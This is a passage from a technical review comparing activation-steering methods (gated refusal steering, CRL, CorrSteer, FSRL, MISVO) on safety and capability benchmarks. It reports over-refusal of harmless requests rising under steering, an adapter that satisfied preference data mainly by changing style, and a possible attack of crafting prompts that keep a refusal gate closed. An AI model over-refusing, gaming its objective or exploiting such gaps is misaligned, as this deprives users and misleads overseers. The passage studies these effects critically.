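| No steering | 32.0% | 12.2% | 91.5% | 63.0% | 77.6% |
| CAST | 46.0% | 63.9% | 95.7% | 61.9% | 75.4% |
| ACT | 30.0% | 66.0% | 83.9% | 59.4% | 72.8% |
| ITI | 49.6% | 68.9% | 89.1% | 60.1% | 74.6% |
| Weighted Activation Steering | 93.0% | 78.9% | 98.8% | 60.8% | 77.1% |

CAST, the hand-designed gate, compares the prompt with a threshold. Adaptive Activation Steering (ACT) scales its strength with trained probes, and Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) adds a constant push at individual attention heads. On Mistral-7B, the trained gate's lead on ToxicChat was even larger. It refused 95.0% of the prompts, while CAST refused 43.3%. On the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the lead nearly vanished, with the trained gate refusing 91.0% of ToxicChat prompts and ITI refusing 89.4%. Both ITI and ACT did better than the trained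 gate on jailbreaks with that model.

The 47-point lead over CAST may not be due to the gate alone, because the methods differ in other ways. Each used its own steering vector, and ITI's pointed from activations on harmful examples towards activations on benign ones, rather than from answering to refusing. ITI and ACT are also weak baselines for this task. Both were developed to make models more truthful, and on both Llama models they made refusals on AdvBench less common than with no steering.

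Hegazy and colleagues also tuned the baselines only lightly. They describe the tuning as "limited" and settled on a strength of 5 for ACT and ITI and 1.5 for CAST. Their own results show how much this can matter:

| Global constant | ToxicChat refusals | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45.2% | 49.9% |
| 1.0 | 68.7% | 49.7% |
| 1.5 | 82.4% | 49.6% |
| 2.0 | 93.0% | 49.8% |
| 3.0 | 94.8% | 45.2% |
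| 4.0 | 95.1% | 42.1% |

With a constant strength of 0.5, the trained gate refused about as often as CAST did. A poor choice of strength can therefore produce a gap as large as the one between the two methods, though it may not be the cause. CAST's results also vary widely between papers. It scored 75.4% on GSM8K here, while *AlphaSteer* reported 0% with the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model.

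The way they counted refusals may also have favoured their method. They searched responses for a list of phrases and used GPT-4o as a second judge for less obvious cases. They had used the same list to build the steering direction, so steering directly raises the probability of the phrases that count as refusals. The list includes "I don't" and "designed to", which also appear in ordinary answers.

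### Refusing harmless requests

The right-hand column of the table above comes from AlpacaEval, which compares the steered model's answers to ordinary instructions with the unsteered model's. A win rate of 50% means steering made no difference. At the chosen constant, the win rate was 49.8%, with a standard error of 1.6 points, so the gate seems to stay nearly closed on such prompts.

The gate does not close completely on harmless prompts. Raising the constant lowered the win rate to 42.1%, but it would have changed nothing if s were zero on every harmless prompt, because the constant multiplies s. Mistral-7B also lost 4.4 points on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and 2.9 on MMLU, which suggests that the gate opened on harmless questions. CAST lost 2.3 and 2.2 points on the same tests.

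Hegazy and colleagues did not run a harder test with harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a frozen program or which household chemicals are unsafe to mix. Their other tests of harmless prompts were MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM8K, where few questions resemble a harmful request, and the benign half of the training data consisted of ordinary instructions. A controller that had learned to steer at any mention of violence or poison would have done well on all of these tests. They also reported AlpacaEval results only for Weighted Activation Steering, so its effect on helpfulness can't be compared with that of CAST.

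Deciding once per prompt has another weakness. If the controller misclassifies a harmful prompt as benign, s stays near zero for the entire reply, whatever the model writes. Hegazy and colleagues warn that an attacker could write prompts to cause this deliberately. A constant vector isn't vulnerable to this attack because its strength doesn't depend on the prompt.

### The untrained layer weights

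They credit much of their result to the layer weights. Since only s appears in the loss, it is worth working out what training does to the rest of the network. With x as the input activations, the controller computes

z = ReLU(Ax + c)

s = b · z + e

w = σ(Wz + g)

where z is the hidden layer, ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and σ squashes each number into the range from 0 to 1. The matrix A serves both outputs, b and e serve only s, and W and g serve only the layer weights.

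Suppose a harmful prompt gives two hidden units the values z = (1, 2), with b = (0.3, 0.1) and e = 0. Then s = 0.5, and the loss is (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25. The gradient with respect to b is 2(s − 1)z = (−1, −2), so training increases b. The gradient with respect to z is 2(s − 1)b = (−0.3, −0.1), which passes back to A. The gradient with respect to W is zero, because W changes only w, which does not affect the loss.

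Under the published loss, no gradients reach this part of the network, although Hegazy and colleagues write that they do so through "an indirect supervision mechanism". W therefore keeps its random initial values, or shrinks towards zero if training used weight decay. The layer weights still change, because training changes the hidden layer, but they are random mixtures of features that the network learned for another purpose.

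The mean layer weight was 0.509, which is consistent with an untrained head. If W holds random numbers centred on zero, the inputs to σ scatter around zero, and σ(0) = 0.5. A trained W could also give this average, so the figure does not prove that the head was untrained. The layer weights also formed different patterns for different kinds of harm, with peaks at certain layers, which Hegazy and colleagues take as evidence of specialization. A random W would produce such patterns too, because different prompts activate different hidden units.

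Their ablation is harder to explain. Setting every layer weight to 0.5 cut refusals on ToxicChat from 93.0% to 71.8% and on jailbreaks from 78.9% to 58.6%. The controller's weights averaged 0.509, so this change reduced the total push by less than 2%. Yet the table of global constants suggests that a fall to 71.8% would require cutting the strength almost in half. Steering only the last ten of the 32 layers, with the controller's own weights, gave 81.2%, which is better than steering all of them uniformly.

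The one random draw may have favoured layers where the push works well. The version without layer weights may also have been a separately trained controller that produced smaller values of s, or the code may use a different loss from the paper. Repeating the experiment with several random heads would test the first explanation. Until then, the 21-point drop is evidence that the distribution of the push over layers may matter, but not that this controller learned a good distribution.

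### A gate at every token

A cleaner way to test gating is to keep the steering method and add only the gate. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, designed a gate that fits on top of any steering method T:

h′ = (1 − g) h + g T(h), with g = σ(θ·h + b)

When T adds a constant αv, this becomes h′ = h + gαv. Each layer computes its own gate g, between 0 and 1, at every token, so it can apply strong steering to a single toxic phrase and almost none to the rest of the reply.

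At each layer, logistic regression fits θ and b to texts that show the unwanted behaviour and texts that steering should leave alone. A model the size of Llama-3.1-8B would need 4,097 parameters per layer, or about 131,000 in total, compared with 42 million for the controller in Weighted Activation Steering. To reduce overfitting, the researchers compress the activations to a few dimensions before fitting. They also average the activations over each text, because nobody has labelled which tokens make a text toxic. The gate is therefore trained on averages over whole texts but applied to single tokens.

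The gate is trained on unsteered activations, but in use it receives activations already changed by steering at earlier layers. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues argue that this mismatch is harmless, because an activation that has already moved away from the unwanted behaviour gets a smaller gate value and is steered less. They took all their measurements with steering active at every chosen layer, so their results already include any harm from the mismatch.

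Adding the gate to existing steering methods, including the contrastive vectors of Panickssery and colleagues, consistently gave a better trade-off between reducing toxicity and preserving the model's abilities. This is the best evidence here that gating itself is useful, because each method was tested with and without the gate. The reported results are also better than those of CAST, *AlphaSteer* and MERA, which sets the strength in proportion to an activation's distance from a probe's boundary.

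MERA shows how similar a trained gate and a hand-designed rule can be. Both methods fit a linear probe to labels and convert its output into a steering strength with a hand-written formula, and they differ only in that formula. If the probe's raw output θ·h + b rises from 1 to 3 to 6, a strength proportional to distance from the boundary triples and then doubles. The gate rises from 0.73 to 0.95 to nearly 1, so it can never exceed the full strength chosen by the engineer. When the probe's classification is uncertain, the gate stays near 0.5 and applies about half the full strength, much like the middle setting that helped with doubtful prompts in the two-type example.

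Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also trained a gate and a steering method together, but their gates initially drifted to about 1 for every input, which amounts to constant steering. Their loss measured how closely the steered activations of toxic texts matched those of acceptable ones. Opening the gate always improved this match, and nothing penalized unnecessary steering. Unlike the layer weights in Weighted Activation Steering, these gates did receive a gradient, but it pushed them to stay open. The researchers fixed this by adding a second loss term that penalizes any change to activations on texts that should stay as they are.

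### Constructed and fitted strength along one direction

Comparing a hand-built strength formula with one fitted to data, while keeping the steering direction fixed, would show what training the gate adds. GPT-6 Astra's edit to the looping Qwen model allows this comparison because it uses a fixed direction u and a strength v·h, where h is the edited layer's internal activation. Barry describes how Astra arrived at v.

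Each edited layer ends in a matrix W, whose columns are the vectors that the layer can add to the residual stream. Column w_j points partly along u, the looping direction, and the edit subtracts α times that part:

w_j → w_j − α (u·w_j) u

With all columns edited, the strength becomes

v·h = −α Σ (u·w_j) h_j = −α u·(Wh)

which is −α times the amount that the layer itself was about to write along u. This is a proportional feedback rule with one setting. If the layer was going to add 0.3 of the looping direction, α = 1 cancels it and α = 3 turns it into −0.6.

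Astra tried several versions on fresh batches of mathematics problems, editing two layers each time. Accuracy was about 9% without the edit and 12.5% with a random direction in place of u. The one-parameter rule above scored 33% at α = 1, 43% at α = 2 and 48% at α = 3. Astra then kept only the 64 columns in each layer that wrote most along u in looping text, raised α to 6 and reached 55%. At α = 3, the one-parameter rule accounted for 39 of the 46 points gained, although scores from different batches are not exactly comparable.

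Barry's linear program instead fits v to tokens labelled as looping or productive. He tested it along Astra's direction and along a second direction he computed from looping and productive passages in Qwen's own output.

| Direction | Strength | GSM8K | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 14.1% | 7.0% | 22.9% |
| Astra's | constructed by Astra | 68.2% | 50.9% | 61.9% |
| Astra's | fitted to labels | 69.6% | 51.7% | 59.7% |
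| from Qwen's own text | fitted to labels | 65.4% | 47.8% | 60.4% |

With the same steering direction, fitting the strength changed the scores by +1.4, +0.8 and −2.2 points. MATH-500 has 500 problems, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about two points, and these differences are too small to show which method is better. Changing the direction lowered scores on both mathematics tests by about four points. The fit did save time, at about a minute per solution.

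Wang and colleagues had more success with training, as their trained "sensing vector" improved on Astra's v. The steering direction stayed the same, so the improvement must come from a better mapping from activations to strength. This does not contradict Barry's result, because his program only had to separate two kinds of token and he limited it to eight columns per layer. Another way of training could therefore find a better v.

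Wang and colleagues also found that the direction matters. Astra built u from short texts it had written itself, with and without repetition, and in their analysis this was substantially more effective than using Qwen's real output. Barry's second direction, which came from real output, also did worse on mathematics.

These gains come from removing a fault. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites an independent run in which the unedited Qwen scored 44% to 52% on MATH-500 with its long-form thinking mode switched off, which is the default setting. This is about the same as its score with Astra's edit. On Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the mathematics score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

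### How much comes from gating and how much from training

In the Qwen results on MATH-500, with a limit of 32,768 tokens, Astra's state-dependent edit gained 44 points and Syed's nearly constant edit gained about 38. Reacting to the state therefore accounts for at most about six points in this comparison, and some of those may come from Astra's different layers and direction. Fitting the strength to labels added 0.8 points in Barry's experiment, and Wang and colleagues' sensing vector also produced some gain.

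Constant steering did so well partly because Qwen was looping on 93% of the problems, so almost every input needed the same correction. In refusal and toxicity tasks, most inputs need no steering, so the gate itself should account for much more of the benefit. The token-level gate of Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues supports this, since it improved the trade-off for steering methods without otherwise changing them.

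It is less clear how much training improves a gate for refusal. Weighted Activation Steering changed the vector and the strength as well as the gate, so its 47-point lead over CAST does not show how much the gate contributed. A trained classifier can recognize inputs that need steering better than one similarity score and a threshold can. The Weighted Activation Steering controller and the token-level gate both learn to recognize these inputs, but an engineer sets the steering strength. Neither gate learns from the finished text which strength works best, and a probe's labels do not include that information.

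## Does reinforcement learning choose better interventions at each token?

Cho and colleagues' Control Reinforcement Learning (CRL) trains its controller on scores for the finished text rather than on labels. At each token, the controller picks one SAE feature to amplify.

### How CRL works

A network with one hidden layer turns the current token's residual stream, taken from one layer of the language model, into a probability for each of about 16,000 features. During training, the controller draws a feature at random according to these probabilities, so it tries many of them. In tests it always takes the most probable one. The update is

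h′ = h + c dᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction of the chosen feature and c is a constant. Cho and colleagues set c from the size of activations on training questions that the model answered correctly. The controller therefore learns which way to push, while the strength stays the same at every token.

The reward r is 1 or 0 for the whole reply, for example 1 for a correct answer, and it applies to every choice made along the way. A second network, the critic, takes in the same activation and predicts the reward, V(h). The advantage of a choice is the difference between the two:

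A = r − V(h)

If the critic predicts 0.6, the feature chosen at that token has an advantage of 0.4 if the answer is right and −0.6 if it is wrong. Features get little credit for right answers on questions where the critic's prediction was already high.

PPO then changes the controller to increase

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) A)

where ρ is the new probability of the chosen feature divided by its probability when the controller chose it, and "clip" keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose a feature had a probability of 2% and an advantage of 0.4. Raising the probability to 2.4% gives ρ = 1.2 and an objective of 0.48. Raising it further leaves the objective at 0.48, so one lucky reply cannot change the controller very much.

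CRL also limits which features the controller may pick. For each reply, the list of permitted features starts small, for instance with features that are often active, and grows to include any feature that becomes active as the model writes. Cho and colleagues designed this method, Adaptive Feature Masking, to stop the controller from settling early on a few features.

The controller and critic for Gemma 2 2B have 84 million parameters, about 3.3% of the language model's size. Each combination of task and layer needs its own training run, which took 37 minutes to 5.5 hours on one GPU. Steering with the trained controller slows generation by 8% to 9%.

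### Results on two models

The table gives accuracy before and after steering. For Gemma, the figures are averages over three random seeds, and the layer for each task was chosen on a validation set. BBQ contains questions that invite answers based on social stereotypes. In its ambiguous half, the text does not say who did what, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. HarmBench measures how often a model refuses harmful requests. XSTest checks whether a model can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that sound alarming.

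| Task | Gemma 2 2B before | after | LLaMA-3.1 8B before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52.06 | 55.37 | 61.41 | 62.33 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions) | 30.30 | 30.49 | 32.13 | 33.16 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | 60.17 | 65.86 | 83.97 | 85.04 |
| BBQ, unambiguous | 84.38 | 84.85 | 90.07 | 90.16 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 3.78 | 4.00 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| GSM8K | 54.62 | 55.65 | – | – |
| HarmBench | 41.46 | 49.12 | 0.71 | 6.07 |
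| XSTest | 86.35 | 87.62 | 61.27 | 59.37 |

Gemma improved on all eight tasks, but by more than 1.3 points on only three: MMLU, ambiguous BBQ and HarmBench. LLaMA gained more than 1.1 points only on HarmBench, and it got worse on XSTest. Cho and colleagues suggest that getting the model to refuse fewer harmless requests means steering against the same features that make it refuse harmful ones.

On MMLU and BBQ, the model writes a single token, the letter of its answer, so CRL makes only one choice per question. These tasks therefore cannot show whether changing features from token to token helps. Evidence for that has to come from the safety tests, with 32 tokens per reply, and GSM8K, with up to 1,024.

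### Valid answers on MMLU

Unsteered Gemma often answered MMLU questions with an asterisk or a blank space, which counted as wrong. Constrained decoding, a much simpler remedy than CRL, lets the model choose only among A, B, C and D. This alone raised accuracy from 51.5% to 55.19%. CRL reached 55.55% in that comparison, an advantage of 0.36 points. With CRL's three-seed average of 55.37%, the advantage would be 0.18 points.

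The gains from fine-tuning and CRL added up to some extent. Accuracy rose from 55.2% to 55.7% after fine-tuning and to 56.1% when CRL was added, again a gain of about half a point at each step.

### A rule and a random choice as controls

Cho and colleagues compared the trained controller with two methods that need no training, one that amplifies a random feature and one that amplifies whichever feature is already most active.

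| Choice of feature | BBQ, ambiguous | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 60.17 | 41.46 |
| Random | 58.36 | 45.35 |
| Random, with masking | 60.16 | 46.96 |
| Most active | 59.94 | 48.03 |
| Trained, without masking | 62.55 | 48.67 |
| Trained, with masking | 65.86 | 49.12 |

On HarmBench, the most-active rule achieved 86% of CRL's gain, and a random feature achieved about half. CRL beat the rule by 1.09 points, less than the 1.59-point standard deviation of CRL's scores across seeds. The unsteered score varied even more, with a standard deviation of 9.05 points. The model always took its most probable token, so without steering it should give the same reply to the same prompt every time, and the variation presumably comes from differences in the test set-up between runs. In a separate single-seed comparison, the unsteered model scored 44.64% and CRL scored 50.25%, a gain of 5.6 points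 rather than 7.7.

The classifier that identified refusals for the HarmBench reward during training also scored the final test, so part of the gain may come from replies it mistakes for refusals. Cho and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that random features, which weren't optimized against the classifier, gained far less than CRL. But the most-active rule wasn't optimized against it either, and gained nearly as much as CRL. Checking the replies with a second classifier or human readers would show how many of the extra refusals are real.

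CRL's best result is on ambiguous BBQ, where the trained controller beat the most-active rule by 5.9 points and the rule did slightly worse than no steering. Training clearly added something beyond the simple rule here, but the size of the gain is less certain, because the single-seed comparison gave 61.88%, compared with 59.10% without steering.

More than half of the BBQ gain depends on masking, which added 3.3 points to the trained controller's score. The model writes only one token, so the list of permitted features never grows. The benefit must therefore come from the short starting list, which makes it easier to find a good feature among 16,000.

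### Fixed features on the same tasks

CRL's tests leave out the most important competitor, a well-chosen fixed intervention such as a tuned vector. However, *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) tested fixed SAE features on the same two models and many of the same tasks.

CorrSteer runs the model on training questions and records how active each feature is while the model writes. It then selects the features whose activity has the highest positive correlation with correct answers, and sets each one's steering strength to its average activity on those answers. One version uses the best feature in the model, another uses the best feature from each layer, and a third keeps only the per-layer features that improve accuracy on validation data. During generation, each version adds the same vector or vectors at every token.

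The table compares them on Gemma. The unsteered column comes from the CorrSteer runs and differs a little from CRL's baseline.

| Task | No steering | One fixed feature | One per layer | One per layer, pruned | CRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52.21 | 52.99 | 55.48 | 54.70 | 55.37 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | 59.46 | 62.39 | 62.06 | 66.00 | 65.86 |
| HarmBench | 46.61 | 46.61 | 73.75 | 66.08 | 49.12 |
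| XSTest | 86.35 | 86.77 | 86.98 | 86.46 | 87.62 |
| GSM8K | 54.44 | 53.63 | 40.34 | 53.10 | 55.65 |

On ambiguous BBQ, the pruned set of fixed features did as well as CRL. A single fixed feature gained 2.9 points, slightly more than the 2.4 points that CRL gained without masking. A fixed intervention can do well here because every question needs the same correction. The pruned features corrected an average of 1,589 wrong answers and made no right answers wrong, so a controller could not have done better by switching steering off for some questions.

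Some of the improvement also has little to do with bias. Fixed features that Cho and colleagues selected on MMLU raised the score on ambiguous BBQ to 64.01%, more than the 62.08% reached in the same run by features selected on BBQ itself. Both tests are multiple choice, so the features may mainly help the model answer in the right form.

The number of layers steered made a large difference on HarmBench. CRL at one layer scored 49.12%, while fixed features at every layer scored 73.75%, though with a standard deviation of nearly nine points. When Cho and colleagues let CRL steer several layers at once, it scored 87.14%. A version with one controller shared by all the layers scored 71.43%, about the same as the fixed features. These results don't include a comparison of trained choices with tuned constants at the same layers and strengths, which would isolate the effect of learning.

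Steering that increases refusals of harmful requests can also make a model refuse more harmless ones. In a test of the fixed features at different strengths, refusals of harmful requests rose from 46.4% without steering to 60.4% at normal strength, while refusals of harmless XSTest requests rose from 2.4% to 21.9%. Cho and colleagues conclude that over-refusal stayed low, despite this ninefold increase. At twice the normal strength, the model collapsed and refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. A controller that distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones, as the gates in the previous section are meant to do, could do much better.

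The GSM8K results are the best evidence for choosing an intervention at each token. All three sets of fixed features lowered the score, and fine-tuning lowered it to 47.0%. A contrastive vector made 722 correct answers wrong and corrected none. CRL raised the score by one point, with standard deviations of 0.16 before and 0.33 after. These results fit Cho and colleagues' argument that a long calculation needs different steering at different steps.

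CRL, which chooses one feature at each token, scored two points higher than the closest comparison, a single fixed feature. But the fixed feature was chosen by correlation, while CRL was trained on the reward and had its layer chosen on validation data. A fixed feature trained on the same reward might have scored as well as CRL.

CorrSteer also needs much less compute. Its procedure took about nine minutes on one consumer graphics card, and it slows generation by less than 0.1%. In *COLD-Steer*'s experiments, steering every token often did no better than steering the prompt alone, which is another reason to question the value of intervening throughout a reply.

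### Transfer between tasks and an inconsistent baseline

If a controller has learned which features a task needs, it should help on related tasks and not on others. Cho and colleagues tested this on four pairs of tasks, using the layer chosen for the training task.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | GSM8K | 31.01 | −10.31 |
| GSM8K | MMLU | 52.24 | +0.18 |
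| HarmBench | XSTest | 86.35 | +1.27 |
| BBQ | MMLU | 53.55 | +1.49 |

The 86.35% score on XSTest is exactly the unsteered model's score in the main results, so there was no gain. The paper reports a gain of 1.27 points, which equals the improvement from the controller trained on XSTest itself, and interprets it as a sign that the two safety tasks share features.

The GSM8K figure has a similar problem. A fall of 10.31 points to 31.01% implies that the unsteered model scored 41.32%, but its score in the main results is 54.62%. The choice of layer cannot explain the difference, because an unsteered model has no steering layer. The two transfers to MMLU used different layers, 20 and 5, and both imply the same unsteered score of 52.06%, which matches the main results. Unsteered accuracy on GSM8K was also about 54% in the CorrSteer runs. If that is the right baseline, the MMLU controller lowered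 accuracy by 23.6 points, more than twice the reported drop.

Either way, a controller trained on one-token answers badly disrupted long calculations, while one trained on long calculations did not harm one-token answers. This difference rules out the simplest kind of general damage, but four pairs, one of them misreported, are weak evidence about which tasks share features.

### Changing the strength after training

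CRL keeps the strength constant, so Cho and colleagues also tried three rules for varying it from token to token. They applied these rules to controllers already trained with a constant strength.

| Strength | HarmBench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 49.75 | 55.65 |
| Proportional to the size of the activation | 45.00 | 41.39 |
| Equal to the feature's own activity | 41.79 | 40.33 |
| Proportional to the critic's prediction | 43.93 | 41.47 |

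All three did worse than the constant strength. The paper's explanation is that the controller had learned to pick features that work at one particular strength. This is plausible, and if it is right, the experiment shows what happens when a controller is used at strengths it wasn't trained for. It leaves open whether a controller that learned strength and feature together would do better.

The baseline problem makes the GSM8K column hard to interpret. The three scores lie within a point of 41.32%, the unsteered score implied by the transfer test. If they came from the same set-up as that test, the rules had almost no effect on the model. If the unsteered score was instead 54.62%, the rules lowered it by more than 13 points. The three HarmBench scores are also close to those of an unsteered model.

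CRL's gain on MMLU depends on the constant c. Accuracy was 53.2% at c = 10, 55.4% at 50 and 52.3% at 100. CRL's whole gain was 3.3 points, so a poor choice of c loses nearly all of it. Cho and colleagues still call the results robust because the scores vary by only about three points.

### What the intervention logs can tell

CRL's developers value it mainly as a research tool. Because the controller picks one named feature per token, it leaves a readable log that shows where two runs with the same beginning diverged. The log also shows how varied the choices were. Their entropy was 2.9 on HarmBench, which corresponds to using about 19 features equally often, and 6.7 on GSM8K, or about 800 features. On HarmBench, then, the controller came close to using a fixed set of features.

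A feature's label is a poor guide to its effect. On GSM8K, a feature labelled as instances of the word "vice" accompanied 11 answers that changed from wrong to right and 4 that changed from right to wrong. For a feature labelled as mathematical expressions or equations, the counts were 1 and 10. Some of this imbalance must be luck, since both features come from lists of the most helpful and most harmful among thousands. In another example, amplifying a feature labelled "emotional relationships" led to the correct answer to a problem about speed.

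Cho and colleagues also propose that early layers hold features for surface form and later layers hold features for abstract meaning. Their eight worked examples are too few to establish this. For a separate math problem about the price of balloons, the main text places the "mathematical proofs" feature in layer 20, but the appendix places it in layer 10.

The critic proved more useful as a diagnostic. On BBQ, its predictions separated questions that steering would correct from those it would spoil, but on MMLU they did not. On HarmBench, its predictions also separated good replies from bad ones, but the controller made little use of this. The researchers therefore predicted that a wider choice of features would help on HarmBench but not on tasks where the critic was the weak point. They retrained with more features per token and more exploration, and the results matched the prediction. HarmBench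 improved in all three runs, by an average of 4.2 points, while MMLU fell by 3.2 points and XSTest by 0.7. The HarmBench gain was about four times CRL's lead over the most-active rule.

### Constant vectors trained on the reward

Unlike fixed steering, CRL learns from reward which interventions to make and changes them from token to token. Reinforcement learning can also train a vector that stays constant across tokens. One such vector still recovered more than half of the gain from full training on mathematics, and one per layer matched full training.

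CorrSteer's failure on GSM8K, where it was compared with CRL, therefore doesn't show that fixed vectors in general must fail at arithmetic. The trained-vector results are not directly comparable with CRL's, because the trained vectors started from base models with much to gain from reinforcement learning, while CRL started from an instruction-tuned Gemma model. Even so, they make a fixed vector trained on reward the obvious baseline for CRL.

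Sinii and colleagues found that how one vector helps throughout a calculation depends on its layer. The last-layer vector mostly changes the first word of the answer. The vector one layer earlier leaves attention almost unchanged and makes process words and structural symbols more likely, which could help throughout a solution. Vectors trained on one model also worked on other models from the same family, which suggests that they do not rely on fine details of a single network.

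Sinii and colleagues take the success of such small changes as evidence that reinforcement learning strengthens skills a model already has. They warn that other tasks may need more capacity than a constant vector offers, and that a wider search over training settings might reveal cases where it falls short. A task that requires the model to behave in opposite ways on different inputs would be a good place to look for such a case.

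### An adapter trained on preferences

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, did compare a state-dependent controller with constant vectors trained for the same goal. Their method, Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning (FSRL), also takes in the residual stream at one layer and acts through SAE features. Unlike CRL, it can change many features at once and can set the strength of each:

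v = sign(q) · max(0, |q| − τ), with q = Wh + b

Here W, b and the thresholds τ are trained, and the SAE turns v into a change to the residual stream. If q is (0.8, −0.5, 0.2) and every threshold is 0.3, then v is (0.5, −0.2, 0), so the adapter strengthens the first feature, weakens the second and leaves the third unchanged. On average, it changed 95 features per token in Gemma-2-2B and 58 in Gemma-2-9B.

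Despite its name, FSRL does not learn by trying interventions and scoring the results. It trains on recorded pairs of replies to the same prompt x, a preferred one y₊ and a rejected one y₋, by minimizing

−log σ((β/|y₊|) log π(y₊ | x) − (β/|y₋|) log π(y₋ | x) − γ)

where |y| is the length of a reply in tokens, and β and γ are constants. The loss falls as the steered model gives the preferred reply a higher average log probability per token than the rejected one. Since the gradient passes back through the language model to every intervention, training does not have to guess which token deserved the credit. An additional penalty keeps the number of changed features small.

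| Model | Version | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Preference loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Original | 30.11 | 55.77 | 53.45 | 6.99 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Full fine-tuning | 50.28 | 61.35 | 4.40 | 2.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B | FSRL | 41.95 | 56.10 | 7.05 | 2.58 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Original | 33.86 | 61.02 | 75.73 | 6.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Full fine-tuning | 58.24 | 59.40 | 77.78 | 2.74 |
| Gemma-2-9B | FSRL | 43.69 | 62.08 | 0.00 | 2.46 |

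Static vectors reduced the preference loss less than the adapter did, which is direct evidence that adapting to the state helps with this objective. But with the adapter, the 9B model lost its ability to do arithmetic and answered no GSM8K questions correctly. FSRL still had a lower loss on that model than full fine-tuning, which preserved arithmetic. A lower loss is therefore not a reliable sign of whether the adapter or a static vector makes the better model. The MMLU gain should also be treated with caution, because unsteered Gemma-2-2B scored 52% in CRL's tests and only 30% here. Trouble with the answer format may again explain some of the difference.

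The SAE features help explain what the adapter learned. Ferrao and colleagues sorted them by their labels into style features, such as lists and punctuation, and alignment features, such as honesty and safety. In the 2B model, the adapter raised the share of style features among active features by 155% and cut the share of alignment features by 44%. Switching off its changes to style features raised the loss from 2.58 to 5.12, compared with only 2.63 when its changes to alignment features were switched off.

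So the adapter satisfied the preference data largely by changing how replies look. Text quality partly recovered when its style changes were disabled. Ferrao and colleagues present FSRL as a way to find such problems rather than to replace fine-tuning, and it revealed one here. The result also shows that a powerful controller can optimize heavily for a flawed objective.

*DSPA*, by Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues, uses preference data to set state-dependent steering without training a controller. It computes a map from the features active in a prompt to the features that should change during the reply. As the model writes, the method modifies only features that are already active at the current token. It improved scores on the conversation benchmark MT-Bench for Gemma-2 2B and 9B and Qwen3-8B, and it was competitive on AlpacaEval.

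### Optimizing the intervention for one prompt

Another option is to skip the controller and search for good interventions separately for each prompt. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, give every position in the reply its own steering vector u_t, added just before the model computes its token scores. All the vectors start at zero. The method, called MISVO, samples a batch of replies, scores them and updates each vector by

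u_t ← u_t + η(g_t − λF_t u_t)

where g_t is a policy gradient that makes the tokens of high-scoring replies more likely, and η is the size of the step. The last term limits how far steering moves the model, with λ setting how strict the limit is.

The matrix F_t comes from the same approximation to KL divergence that Policy Gradient Steering uses. For a small push, the KL divergence at one token is about half the variance of the changes in the token scores, weighted by the unsteered probabilities:

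KL ≈ ½ uᵀFu = ½ Var(Wu)

W is the matrix that turns activations into token scores. In the "Sure" and "Sorry" example from the introduction, steering lowered one score by 0.4 and raised the other by 2.8. With probabilities of 73% and 27%, the variance is 2.01 and the estimated KL is 1.01, compared with a true KL of 0.89. A push that raised both scores equally would not be penalized, because softmax would give the same probabilities. Penalizing the length of u instead would give a harmless push the same penalty as a disruptive one of equal length.

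Entesari and colleagues compared MISVO with best-of-N sampling, which generates unsteered replies and keeps the one with the highest score. Both methods generated 256 replies per prompt for the smaller models and 1,024 for the larger ones. They also tested AISP, an earlier method that searches for steering vectors by sampling. The first four rows of the table give a reward model's scores for replies to questions from people online. The last three give the percentage of tests passed by Python programs, and their AISP results are from the better of two settings.

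| Task and model | Best-of-N | AISP | MISVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, LFM2.5 1.2B | 8.70 | 9.09 | 9.29 |
| Questions, Gemma 3 4B | 9.10 | 9.27 | 9.56 |
| Questions, Llama 3 8B | 9.78 | 11.07 | 10.80 |
| Questions, Phi-4 14B | 9.81 | 10.00 | 10.25 |
| Programs, LFM2.5 1.2B | 70.3% | 67.5% | 73.9% |
| Programs, Gemma 3 4B | 73.9% | 74.2% | 76.1% |
| Programs, Llama 3 8B | 73.3% | 70.8% | 73.3% |

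MISVO came first in five of the seven comparisons and tied with best-of-N in another. Its margins on programs are small, and its scores there had standard deviations of 1.4 to 2.7 points over three seeds. On both tasks, the scorer that guided the search also produced the final scores. Entesari and colleagues mention this for the reward model, but it applies to the programs too, since MISVO searched for code that passed the same tests used in the results. A programmer who already had a complete set of tests could use MISVO this way, but the scores are weaker evidence of how well it writes code that must also pass tests nobody has written yet.

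In a test with the smallest model, MISVO's limit on KL divergence lowered the KL without reducing the reward. Steering without a limit reached a reward of 9.31 and a KL of 162, summed over the reply. With the limit, the reward was 9.60 and the KL was 47.5. Penalizing the length of the steering vectors kept the KL below 1, but the reward of 8.39 was lower than the 8.89 from best-of-N. The test included only one configuration of each method, so a weaker length penalty might have done better.

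MISVO adapts its vectors to each prompt but does not adjust them as the reply is generated. The vector for the tenth token is the same whatever the first nine tokens are, so an unexpected word early on can leave later vectors unsuited to the reply. A controller such as CRL's can respond to that word, and once trained it needs to generate only one reply per prompt. MISVO must generate hundreds of replies for each new prompt, which makes sense only when a reliable scorer is available and a better answer justifies the delay.

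## Does a learned supervisor choose better moments to redirect an agent?

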